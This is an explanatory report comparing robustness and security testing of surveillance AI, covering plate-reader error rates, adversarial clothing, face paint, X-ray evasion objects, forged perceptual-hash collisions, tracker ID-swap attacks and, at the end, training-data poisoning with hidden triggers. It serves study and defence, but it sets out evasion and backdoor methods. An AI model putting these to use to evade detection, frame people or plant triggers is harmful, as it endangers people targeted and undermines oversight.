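Public reports on number-plate readers often combine several kinds of failure in one error rate. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covers August and September 2025, is the source of the 161 wrong stolen-car alerts that 404 Media reported. The review confirms that none of them was a misread, because officers had verified that the camera read each plate correctly. The Inspector General suggests that one likely cause is a delay in updating records, which can leave a plate on the stolen-car list after police have recovered the car.

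News reports turned the 161 alerts into an error rate. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* relays a figure of 32.3%, which compares the 161 alerts with 337 others that led police to a stolen car:

161 / (161 + 337) = 32.3%

This leaves out most of the alerts. The system flagged 5,911 different plates, and for 4,575 alerts officers either recorded that they took no action or recorded nothing, which the software stores as "no action taken". Nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. The 161 alerts are 2.7% of all 5,911 plates, but that isn't a misread rate either, and the review does not give one. The alerts also came from Axon cameras inside police cars, not from Flock's roadside cameras. The review counts alerts, not stops, so it does not support Slashdot's summary, in which all 161 alerts ended with police stopping an innocent driver. The Inspector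 General warns that the data are incomplete, partly because about 140 roof-mounted cameras do not record what officers did after an alert.

The same review includes some cases of deliberate evasion. Police found 24 stolen plates on cars that nobody had reported stolen, and the Inspector General describes moving a plate from an inconspicuous car to a stolen one as a way to avoid capture. The camera reads such a plate correctly, so a better-trained model would not help, and testing the model's resistance to adversarial examples would not reveal the problem.

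In Roseville, the software did misread plates. The Roseville Police Department counted 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, of which 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct. This is the department's own count, not an outside audit. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024 but puts general accuracy at more than 96% of plate characters read correctly.

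A number plate reader that gets each character right 96% of the time reads a whole seven-character plate correctly only about 75% of the time, if errors are independent. So few passing cars are on a watchlist that accidental matches can outnumber real ones, as they can when face recognition searches a crowd for wanted people.

According to the department, none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the camera image with the listed plate and checks with the agency that listed it, and an officer then has to see the physical plate before stopping anyone. These checks work well against false alerts, but they can't catch a listed car that the reader misses, because they start only after an alert.

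If someone altered a license plate to avoid recognition and succeeded, the attack would leave no trace in either city's figures, which count only alerts. Some people are interested in such attacks. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026), for example, describes a security researcher who designs clothing patterns and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance software. Testers have to drive altered plates past a working reader to find out how often it misses them.

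### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

Evidence is mixed on whether models that stay accurate in fog and noise also resist attacks, and most of it comes from images of everyday objects rather than faces or license plates. If such models did resist attacks, one test could assess both robustness and security.

Ford and colleagues found the closest link. For a linear model, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a picture, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

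d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For 1% this point is −2.33, so with σ at 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, is 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of only 1% in noise therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies themselves, which is the square-root factor of the linear argument again.

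Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several image networks and found them at roughly the distances the formula predicts, even though neural networks are not linear. They also used a theorem that holds for any model. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the noisy copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A model that makes mistakes in random noise will therefore almost certainly have adversarial examples too.

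Passing a noise test could rule out nearby adversarial examples only if the test were enormous. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 noisy copies of a picture and the model gets every one right. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. For a linear model, this would put the nearest error 0.34 away from the original picture, about 16 times closer than the noisy copies. The tester could rule out an error within 0.5 only by showing that the error rate in noise is below about 3 in 10 million.

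Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked examples, helps with some ordinary disturbances. In tests by Ford and colleagues, it improved a CIFAR-10 network's results on noisy and blurred pictures but made them worse in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, the adversarially trained network got 55.3% of pictures right, while the ordinary one got 85.7%. A police force that chose the adversarially trained network to protect against attacks could get a camera that does worse in fog.

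Robustness to changed circumstances, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) defines separately, means that a model keeps working on pictures from a new source, not just on existing pictures artificially altered with noise or fog filters. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), using 204 models trained for ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions.

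A more accurate model usually does better on new pictures as well, so Taori and colleagues first had to remove that effect. Suppose that one model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. The researchers define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

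where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new pictures, and β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach on those new pictures. A positive ρ means that the model does better than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

Taori and colleagues then compared ρ on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, with robustness to artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for disturbances such as noise and blur, and −0.05, practically zero, for gradient attacks. Resistance to attacks therefore did not predict robustness to new photographs. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several kinds of new pictures, and even that did little on ImageNetV2, where it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points at best.

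Adversarially trained models did do better in some tests, though. On video, where the test takes the worst answer among neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person, they were 6.7 points above expectation on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. Ordinary versions of the same network were still more accurate outright, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second, so the gain may be of limited use for a camera that watches people walk by. On pictures of paintings, sculptures and the like, one adversarially trained network was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

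Two papers from 2026 help explain why the results are mixed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies shortcuts in training data. In one standard dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Similarly, a knife detector trained mainly on knives in people's hands might learn to look for hands. The paper's model has a core feature that always matches the label and a shortcut that matches it only sometimes. The researchers trained a classifier, altered the training data to attack it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data.

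The second classifier relied less on the shortcut when the shortcut was only moderately reliable and the attack limited the change to each input value. When the shortcut was right nearly all the time, the attacks reduced this reliance only if the core feature was easier to learn than the shortcut. In many other cases they increased it. Wang and colleagues checked this on artificial data, including with standard adversarial training. The conditions are therefore fairly clear in theory, but a police force would rarely know whether its supplier's data met them.

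*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that connect pictures with text, including the widely used CLIP and versions of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes. The attack-resistant versions did worse than ordinary CLIP both on unaltered photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong (34.17% correct) and on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a sticker naming something else (31.6%). SigLIP2, a newer model family, did best overall. The researchers suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, which would fit what Taori and colleagues found.

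The sticker result also matters for security testing, because training against pixel changes appears to have made the models more vulnerable to misleading stickers, a deliberate attack that anybody can carry out with a pen. A low adversarial error under one threat model is therefore weak evidence of security under another.

### How official texts draw the line

Official texts disagree, partly over terminology, about where robustness ends and security begins. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, places accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", one of its characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. It covers attacks under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient". Resilience is the ability to return to normal after something unexpected goes wrong. Security includes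 resilience as well as avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks.

NIST's guide to attacks uses these terms less consistently. Vassilev and colleagues adopt the framework's concepts of security, resilience and robustness, but note that people often use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks. A supplier who advertises a robust face matcher may therefore mean that it works in the rain, that it resists adversarial examples, or both, so the buyer has to ask which test the claim is based on.

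The EU's AI Act covers robustness and security in separate paragraphs of the same article. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Redundancy, such as backup systems, is one way to achieve this. Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

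The checkpoint example shows why the two paragraphs need different evidence. Three identical cameras provide sensible redundancy under Article 15(4), because one can take over when another fails. But they may protect little better than one against the attacks covered by Article 15(5), since a pattern that fools the first can fool all three. Article 15(5) may also have a gap, because a supplier who plants a backdoor in its own product is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

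A review that the UK government commissioned from Queen's University Belfast makes the sharpest separation. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, counts only risks that involve a malicious attacker. It excludes safety, reliability, bias, explainability and even trustworthiness, which NIST treats as the general term that includes security. This narrow definition kept the literature manageable. The search found about 18,000 publications, and the final analysis covered 415. Under the same definition, the Roseville misreads would not count as a security problem, although they could have led to somebody's arrest.

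The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, combine resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility in a single requirement, "technical robustness and safety". This grouping is reasonable for a document meant to remind developers of what can go wrong. It is less helpful as a test plan, because a good accuracy result could make the whole requirement look satisfied.

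### The European deadline and the missing standards

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to police forces yet. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include remote biometric identification and various uses in law enforcement and border control. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the obligations for risk management, data governance and human oversight. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Annex III does not name ordinary number-plate readers, so the deadline may not affect them.

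In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) regards the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and calls the amendments mostly cosmetic, because they give everyone more time without fixing the rules. Someone who thinks the rules are about right could instead object to the delay itself, because police forces can go on buying systems for another 16 months before Article 15 applies.

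Article 15 sets no error rates and prescribes no tests. European standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a supplier who follows a standard the Commission has formally accepted can presume its product complies. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on ten subjects, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. At the end of 2025, the standard on accuracy and robustness and the separate one on cybersecurity were still drafts, and the Commission cited the lack of finished standards as a reason to postpone the Act's deadlines. Suppliers need final versions well before December 2027, because they can't design a security test of a face-matching system, carry it out and act on the results in a few weeks.

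### Practical reasons for separate assessments

Reliability testing is largely a matter of sampling. The tester needs enough correctly labelled pictures that represent normal use. Security testing is a search for the worst case, which takes different skills. *CoEvolution* (Makris, Fournaris and colleagues, 2025) points out that using the available attack software correctly requires strong knowledge of AI security. Someone skilled at running face-recognition trials may not know how to attack the system, and a tester with little experience of attacks will make it look safer than it is.

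A security test also needs a realistic threat model. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues analysed 323 academic papers and found that 60% used white-box attacks and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. They call such threat models unrealistic and found no evaluation of defences "in the wild". A police force therefore needs a different test to find out what a person in the street could do.

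The two kinds of results also need different handling. The Roseville Police Department could publish its misread rate without helping anyone avoid its cameras. But if security testers find a pattern that defeats a camera, publishing it before the supplier has fixed the problem would help anyone who wants to avoid the camera. The testers have to tell the supplier and any other police force that uses the same software, while keeping the details from everyone else. If they keep everything secret, though, the public has to take the police force's word that the system is secure. One compromise is to publish the threat model and the attack's success rate but not the pattern.

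An attack also requires a different response from an ordinary failure. After ordinary misreads, a police force can move a camera or correct a list. After an attack, it also has to find out who was responsible, how long the attack has been going on and which earlier results it can still trust.

Security results also go out of date faster. Makris and colleagues note that attacks undermine a basic assumption of machine learning, that the data a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. A camera's ordinary error rate stays roughly the same as long as the camera, the place and the passers-by do. Attackers learn from failures and from each other. Suppose that a system misses 1% of the wanted people who walk past it, and that 1% of wanted people wear a pattern that works 60% of the time. The overall miss rate is then

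0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0159

or about 1.6%, which a police force could easily mistake for an unlucky month. If half of them wear the pattern, the miss rate rises to 30.5%, although neither the model nor the pattern has changed. The last reliability report would still say 1%.

### The case for looking at both together

The main objection to separate assessments is that the failures they look for often have a common cause, which two separate teams can both miss. Makris and colleagues propose assessing security, trust and robustness together throughout an AI system's life, with a record of tests and fixes that stays with the model. They describe a plan for doing this but do not show that it finds more problems than separate teams do.

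The checkpoint example supports the objection. Suppose that on 1% of days, thick fog makes each camera miss half of the people it should recognise, and that misses on clear days bring each camera's overall miss rate to 1%. On a foggy day, a banned visitor has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, chance of getting past all three cameras. For someone who comes on a random day, the chance is about 1 in 800, not one in a million. A reliability team that measured each camera separately would report a 1% miss rate and see nothing wrong, and a security team that looked only for adversarial patterns would not test for fog. Yet an attacker needs no technical skill to wait for a foggy day and get the 12.5% chance.

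This is a good argument for sharing information, but not for merging the results into one score, because a single average would also hide the foggy days. It makes more sense for each team to report its own figures and give the other its list of failures. The security team can then check whether an attacker could cause or wait for each ordinary failure, and the reliability team can check whether each successful attack points to a weakness that also causes accidents.

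Some tests are useful to both teams. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had already defeated, and found that none improved the model's accuracy in random noise. A noise test takes little effort, needs no expertise in attacks and would have given an early warning about all of them. Failing the test doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, because they also found a model for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but was no better in noise.

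## Laboratory experiments with altered images and objects

To test an evasion attack, researchers show a model the same people or objects with and without the attack and count how often it gets each version wrong. Most use models that anyone can download, presumably because suppliers rarely let outsiders test commercial ones.

A good experiment has two controls. One is a test without an attack, because every model misses some people anyway. The other is a random pattern of the same size, which shows how many of the missed detections come from covering part of a person. Suppose that a detector misses 10% of people in ordinary clothes, 25% in clothes with a random pattern and 80% in clothes with a designed one. Researchers would usually report an attack success rate of 80%, but the design of the pattern explains only 55 percentage points of it.

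Experiments like this can prove that a weakness exists. By changing one thing at a time, researchers can also find out how the weakness varies with the model, distance or angle. They cannot find out how often the attack would work on an untested system, because the volunteers, rooms and models in a study are not a random sample. An 80% success rate in a study gives a police force good reason to test its own cameras, but does not reliably predict the result.

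### Hiding a person from a detector

To hide from a person detector, someone has to push the detector's confidence score below its threshold. The usual starting point in this literature is a printed patch held in front of the body, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé described in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). They used gradient methods to design the patch against YOLOv2, an open-source detector, with full knowledge of the model. They then pasted it digitally onto the people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs.

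With the best patch, the detector found 26.5% of the people. With a patch of random noise it found 87.1%, so noise alone accounts for about 13 percentage points of the 73.5% attack success rate. Without a patch it found 100%, but only because the researchers used its own detections in the original photographs as the correct answers and did not count anyone it had missed.

Thys and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. It seemed to work quite well as long as the holder kept it in the right position, but they published only example footage, without a success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

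Their method did much worse in a later comparison, where it hid between 25% and 35% of people from four other detectors in photographs from the same collection. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference, reports the comparison and describes a new adversarial T-shirt. The shirt looks plain black at first, so a guard has no particular reason to notice it. Within 50 seconds of being switched on, it shows a pattern meant to hide the wearer from both visible-light and infrared cameras.

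Long and colleagues first tested their patterns digitally on YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR. They could run detectors while designing the patterns, so this is close to a white-box attack. In visible-light images, the patterns hid 54.4% of people from YOLOv3 and 38.4% from DETR. The rates for the other two detectors fell in between. In infrared images, success rates ranged from 80.2% to 88.6%.

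A site that uses both kinds of camera, and raises an alert when either one detects a person, is harder to evade. If the two cameras' misses were independent, the YOLOv3 figures would give

0.544 × 0.854 = 0.465

or about 46%, and the DETR figures about 31%. This is only a rough guide, because the visible and infrared results come from different sets of pictures, and the same awkward pose could hide someone from both cameras.

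The evidence from physical tests is more limited. The team made T-shirts from ten of the best patterns and filmed people wearing them in a lift, a room, a shopping mall and a street. The abstract reports a success rate above 80% in real scenes, but the paper presents these tests as example frames and does not give the number of wearers, recordings or failures. The rate is also well above the paper's digital results for visible light, although attacks usually become weaker in physical tests. The most convincing evidence is a before-and-after control. In one example, the infrared and visible-light detectors found a person with confidence scores of 0.84 and 0.85 without the shirt, and both scores fell below 0.4 with it on. Beyond 30 metres, the shirt became less effective against visible-light detectors but still worked in infrared.

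Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a better-documented test in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. Five volunteers wore adversarial clothing, clothing with a random pattern or ordinary clothes while a phone and a thermal camera filmed them from every side, indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The researchers took 5,220 pairs of images from the 116 videos. They tested five detectors, three of which combine the visible and thermal images at an early, middle or late stage of processing. The other two are versions of YOLOv11 that each use one kind of image.

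The first five rows below give the share of people that these detectors missed. The last two come from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), which tested thermal clothing worn by volunteers against YOLOv9.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early combination | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Middle combination | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
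| Late combination | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |
| YOLOv9, thermal, indoors | 7.1% | 26.5% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv9, thermal, outdoors | 8.4% | 23.0% | 76.9% |

Random control patterns had almost no effect on the first five detectors, so nearly all of the attacks' effect on them came from the design. Against YOLOv9, a random pattern added 15 to 19 points, so the design accounts for only part of the effect. The YOLOv9 attack also weakened quickly beyond 8 metres.

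Zhu and colleagues averaged 99.6% in digital tests of the same design, compared with 71.0% on real people. Their effective sample is also smaller than 5,220, because pictures taken a second apart in the same video are nearly alike. Only five people took part, so the study provides little evidence of how much the result varies from one body to another.

These physical results all assume an attacker who knew the detector. The digital transfer tests give an idea of how widely success could vary for attackers who don't. A pattern designed against the early-combination detector hid 99.0% of people from the middle-combination detector, 11.2% from the late-combination detector and 1.0% from YOLOv11. A pattern designed against several detectors at once did better, with success rates between 76.4% and 99.0% on four detectors not used in its design. A site's operators cannot tell from these figures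 how well such a pattern would work against their own detector.

Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as missed if the detector's confidence was below 0.6, while Long and colleagues used 0.5 and Thys and colleagues 0.4. A detection with a confidence of 0.55 therefore counts as a miss in Zhu's study but not in the other two. Zhu's rates also include people the detector would have missed in ordinary clothes, whom Long's formula excludes. By Long's formula, the 73.5% in the first row would be 69%.

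### When the tracker finds the person again

A security camera produces many frames a second, so hiding someone in most of them may achieve nothing. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, review the field from this point of view. They classify attacks in four ways:

- whether the system judges single frames or builds up evidence over time
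- which sensors it uses
- what carries the attack, such as a patch, a garment or something the wearer can switch on
- what the attacker wants to cause, such as a missed person, a false alarm or a mix-up of identities

Tracking software gives each person a number and uses their recent movement to predict where the box around them will be in the next frame. It compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones, usually by how much they overlap, and chooses the pairing that fits best overall. If the detector briefly misses someone, the tracker can keep predicting their position and give them the same number when the detector finds them again. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore argue that an attack with a high success rate on single frames may be weak against a surveillance system.

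Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) state in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that an attack on the detector has to work in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds of video at 30 frames a second, to affect tracking. At the best success rate in Zhu's experiment, 79.2%, the system would still detect the wearer in about 12 of the 60 frames.

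However, an average can hide long gaps. The same 79% could mean that the detector misses about four frames in every five throughout, or that it loses the person from some angles and finds them easily from others. In the second case, someone could cross a short stretch of ground unseen. Researchers would have to report how long the misses last, as well as how many there are, to distinguish the two cases.

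Dela Cruz and colleagues propose testing in five stages: digital images, physical tests at short range, changes of camera and distance, tracking over time, and several sensors together with attacks that can be switched on. Most papers cover only the early stages. Zhu's study covers distance and two sensors but measures success frame by frame.

Attacks on identity need their own measure because the detector may still find everyone. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on printed patches by the team behind the thermal T-shirt, proposed the identity obfuscation rate. This is the number of times the tracker changes a person's identity number, divided by the largest number of changes possible in the video. The team pasted patches onto half of the boxes in standard pedestrian videos and ran ByteTrack, a widely used tracker.

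The patch method of Thys and colleagues scored 76.7% on a measure that combines false boxes with identity changes, but only 7.4% on identity changes alone. It badly disrupted the detector but hardly affected the tracker's ability to keep identities consistent. A patch designed to disrupt the tracker scored 89.6% on the combined measure and 79.5% on identity changes alone.

The paper again gives examples of the printed version but no success rate. It does include useful controls, in which plain white, plain black and ordinary photographic patches of the same size did not disrupt the tracking. The designed patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, which is closer than most people come to a pole-mounted camera.

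Wang and colleagues tested an attack in which a person walks near someone else in a way that makes the tracker swap their ID numbers, without altering anyone's appearance. In 100 simulated runs of a pedestrian surveillance scene, an attacker who knew the tracker's details succeeded every time. The same movements worked in 74% to 93% of runs against five other trackers whose details the attacker did not know. When two simulated pedestrians crossed paths at random, none of the six trackers confused them in 100 runs.

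People were less successful than the simulated attacker. On a terrace below a rooftop camera, a volunteer who knew nothing about the tracker tried two ways of walking, 40 times each. The real-world tests also included filming from a parked or moving car, and the highest success rate against any tracker was 45%. That figure rests on a looser definition of success than the simulation's, which required both numbers to swap and stay swapped, while the real tests counted a single transfer. Trackers that also compare people's appearance generally resisted better when the two people wore different clothes.

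If an operator has marked the attacker as a suspect, the mark can move to a passer-by. Wang and colleagues mention wrongful accusation as a possible result. Someone who replays the video would probably see the mistake, so the danger is greatest when a guard acts on the number alone, or when another program uses it without human review.

### Face paint and ten recognition models

Clothing that defeats a person detector may not affect a face matcher, which uses different features. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether painted patterns could stop face recognition models from matching two photos of the same person. They designed each pattern with full knowledge of one model, then tried it on all ten models in the study. Seven were convolutional networks and three were transformers, a newer design. Each pattern had to work on every face, so that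 an attacker would not need to design one for each wearer.

The researchers took 1,120 photos of twenty people in five poses and at two distances. Each person appeared without paint, with a random painted pattern and with two designed patterns. The photos were sharp and the lighting was constant, which made the attack harder. The researchers also set each model's threshold using the unpainted photos from the same sessions.

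Without paint, the models recognised 99.5% of same-person pairs on average. The random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the better of the two designed patterns to 80.2%. Results varied widely between models, as shown here for that pattern.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
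| IResNet50, artificial faces (SFace) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| IResNet50, artificial faces (IDiff-Face) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50, real faces | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |

All ten models look about equally good before the attack, so a buyer who compared only the "no paint" column would have no reason to prefer IResNet18 to a FaceNet model. Under attack, IResNet18 still recognised 97.2% of pairs, while one FaceNet model missed half of them.

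The differences are hard to predict from a description of the model. Three of the IResNets were trained on the same real faces and differ mainly in size, yet the smallest and the largest resisted the paint much better than the middle one. The pattern was also more effective against some other models than against the one used to design it. The researchers designed it on TransFace, which still recognised 90.7% of pairs, while both FaceNet models, which were not used in the design, did far worse.

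Borsukiewicz and colleagues had previously tested the patterns on artificial images, using an image generator to apply the paint to photos of 32 people. In these images, the same pattern reduced average recognition to 26.2%. The paint therefore defeated the models about three times in four in the simulation, compared with one time in five on real faces. The simulation still ranked the patterns and models in broadly the right order, so it is useful for choosing what to test on people.

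The study compared pairs of photos, whereas a police camera searches a watchlist. The researchers expect the paint to work better in searches of very large databases. Some participants reported that they could not unlock their phones while wearing it, which is plausible if phones use a strict threshold, but these anecdotes do not show how the paint would affect a watchlist search. An officer could also easily notice the paint, and the researchers say that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide it better.

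The experiment tested whether paint helps people avoid recognition, but not whether it helps them pass as someone else, which is the aim of submitting a morphed passport photo.

### Objects in baggage X-rays

X-ray scanners remove most of the colours and surface patterns that attacks on ordinary cameras depend on. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether small printed objects, packed in the same bag as a prohibited item but not covering it, could stop a detector from recognising the item.

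The researchers measured the detectors' performance by mean average precision, or mAP. This combines the share of prohibited items that a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, and averages the result over the types of item. A perfect detector scores 100%. In digital, white-box tests on pictures of knives and scissors, the score of a detector called DOAM fell from 74.0% to 23.1%. Added objects that the researchers had not optimised reduced it only to 67.8%, so extra clutter explains little of the drop. Three other detectors gave similar results.

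For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed the objects and collected 80 X-ray images of bags containing them. They had designed the objects using one detector, but tested them on others without using any knowledge of those models.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Attacker's best arrangement | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| Slightly disturbed arrangement | 51.0% | 57.4% |
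| Random arrangement | 76.2% | 75.6% |

The attack depends heavily on how the objects lie in the bag. If they shifted in transit, the result could be closer to the last row than to the second, and an attacker could not check before the bag was scanned.

The mAP score falls when the detector misses an item, but also when it gives a correctly placed box the wrong label or draws a box where there is nothing. A screener would open the bag in many of those latter cases, so a fall in mAP from 91% to 33% does not mean that 58% of the prohibited items would get through. In a digital comparison, Liu and colleagues tried a version of the attack meant to make items disappear altogether. It caused more missed items than the standard version (1,632 against 1,274) but left mAP higher (38.8% against 23.1%), so ranking the attacks by mAP would make the more dangerous one look weaker.

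The paper overstates its physical test by describing it as a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. The scanner was a commercial model common in stations and airports, but the manufacturer's detection software is a trade secret, so the researchers used their own detectors. The test therefore shows that the attack can work in real scans, but the software that airports use remains untested. The experiment also did not measure whether human screeners would miss the items.

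*X-Adv* is still a standard reference. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), which presents a new X-ray detector, cites it as evidence that physical objects can defeat such detectors. It also cites a study in which heavy clutter and a change of scanner were enough to reduce detection substantially. An airport testing its own detector would need to separate these ordinary losses from the effect of an attack.

### Missed and forged matches in image hashing

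Police and online platforms look for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing fingerprints, or hashes. A perceptual hash is designed to stay almost the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Let h(X) be the hash of picture X, and let d be the distance between two hashes. The software reports a match between X and a known image Y when

d(h(X), h(Y)) ≤ T

where T is the threshold. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) describes the usual trade-off: raising T reduces missed matches and increases false ones.

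To cause a missed match, an attacker alters a known illegal image until its hash differs from the original's by more than the matching threshold T. To cause a false match, the attacker alters a harmless picture until its hash is close to that of an image in the database, which cryptographers call a collision.

The evidence on missed matches conflicts. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) tested NeuralHash, a neural network that Apple developed to check photos on users' own devices. An attacker who could calculate gradients could avoid detection with only minor changes to an image. The paper also concluded that NeuralHash was not robust against attacks that use no gradients. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested NeuralHash together with PhotoDNA and PDQ, two other widely used hashes, and found all three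 notably robust against black-box evasion.

The difference between white-box and black-box attacks explains part of the disagreement, but not the two papers' opposite findings on attacking NeuralHash without gradients. Those findings may differ because the papers allow different amounts of visible damage to the image, and severe enough damage can defeat a hash. An evasion success rate therefore means little without a stated limit on how much the image may change.

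Forced false matches are better established, at least for NeuralHash. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a study of scanning on users' devices, reports that anonymous people produced several collisions within 48 hours after the NeuralHash code was published. They also released a toolkit for making more. This was not a controlled experiment and gives no success rate, but anyone can verify a collision by calculating the two hashes and comparing them. The paper warns that people could use colliding images to flood the system with false alarms.

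A forged match is more serious for the person whose device it is on. A simple safeguard against accidental matches is to act only when a device contains several. Suppose that the hash wrongly flags one unrelated picture in a million, and that a phone holds 20,000 pictures. The average number of accidental matches is then 0.02 per phone. If the accidents are independent, the chance of three or more is about

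0.02³ / 6 ≈ 0.0000013

or roughly 1 in 760,000. Three matches on one phone would look like strong evidence against its owner.

That reasoning fails if someone can force collisions. A person who sends the owner three forged pictures has deliberately produced the "1 in 760,000" event, and the owner may have saved them without noticing anything unusual. The supplier's false-match rate is still correct for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't apply to forged ones. An investigator who quoted it in a statement would make the case against an innocent person sound far stronger than it is.

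*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* describes a related misuse. A government or organisation that controls the scanning system could spread manipulated images on social media, and the system would flag users who had downloaded them. These false matches would identify people interested in a particular subject.

As one countermeasure, the paper suggests calculating a second hash on a server, where the attacker can't access it. A forged picture would have to match under both hashes, which is much harder to arrange without access to the second. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) concentrates on missed matches but also measures collisions, because a change that makes evasion harder could cause more unrelated pictures to match.

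The most direct way to check a match is to open the file. An investigator who sees a harmless picture can dismiss the match, provided this happens before anyone reports the owner, seizes the phone or makes an arrest.

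## Laboratory experiments with poisoned data, hidden triggers and planted instructions

An attacker who can tamper with training data can teach a model to make a particular mistake in response to a trigger, a signal that only the attacker knows. Patches, face paint and forged hashes, by contrast, target a finished model. To measure the effect of poisoning, researchers train one model on clean data and another on the same data with poisoned examples added, then test both with and without the trigger. If the attack works, the two models do equally well on ordinary inputs, and only the poisoned one fails when the trigger is present.

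### How training ties a trigger to a wrong answer

Suppose a company trains a model to sort X-ray images of bags into "search" and "clear", using 100,000 labelled images. An attacker adds another 100, each showing a knife next to a small metal star, and labels them "clear". A model that has learned to respond to knives classifies these images as "search", which counts as an error because the labels are false. Weakening the response to knives would remove these errors but cause new ones on thousands of ordinary images. Linking the star to "clear" removes them without causing new ones, because no ordinary image contains a star.

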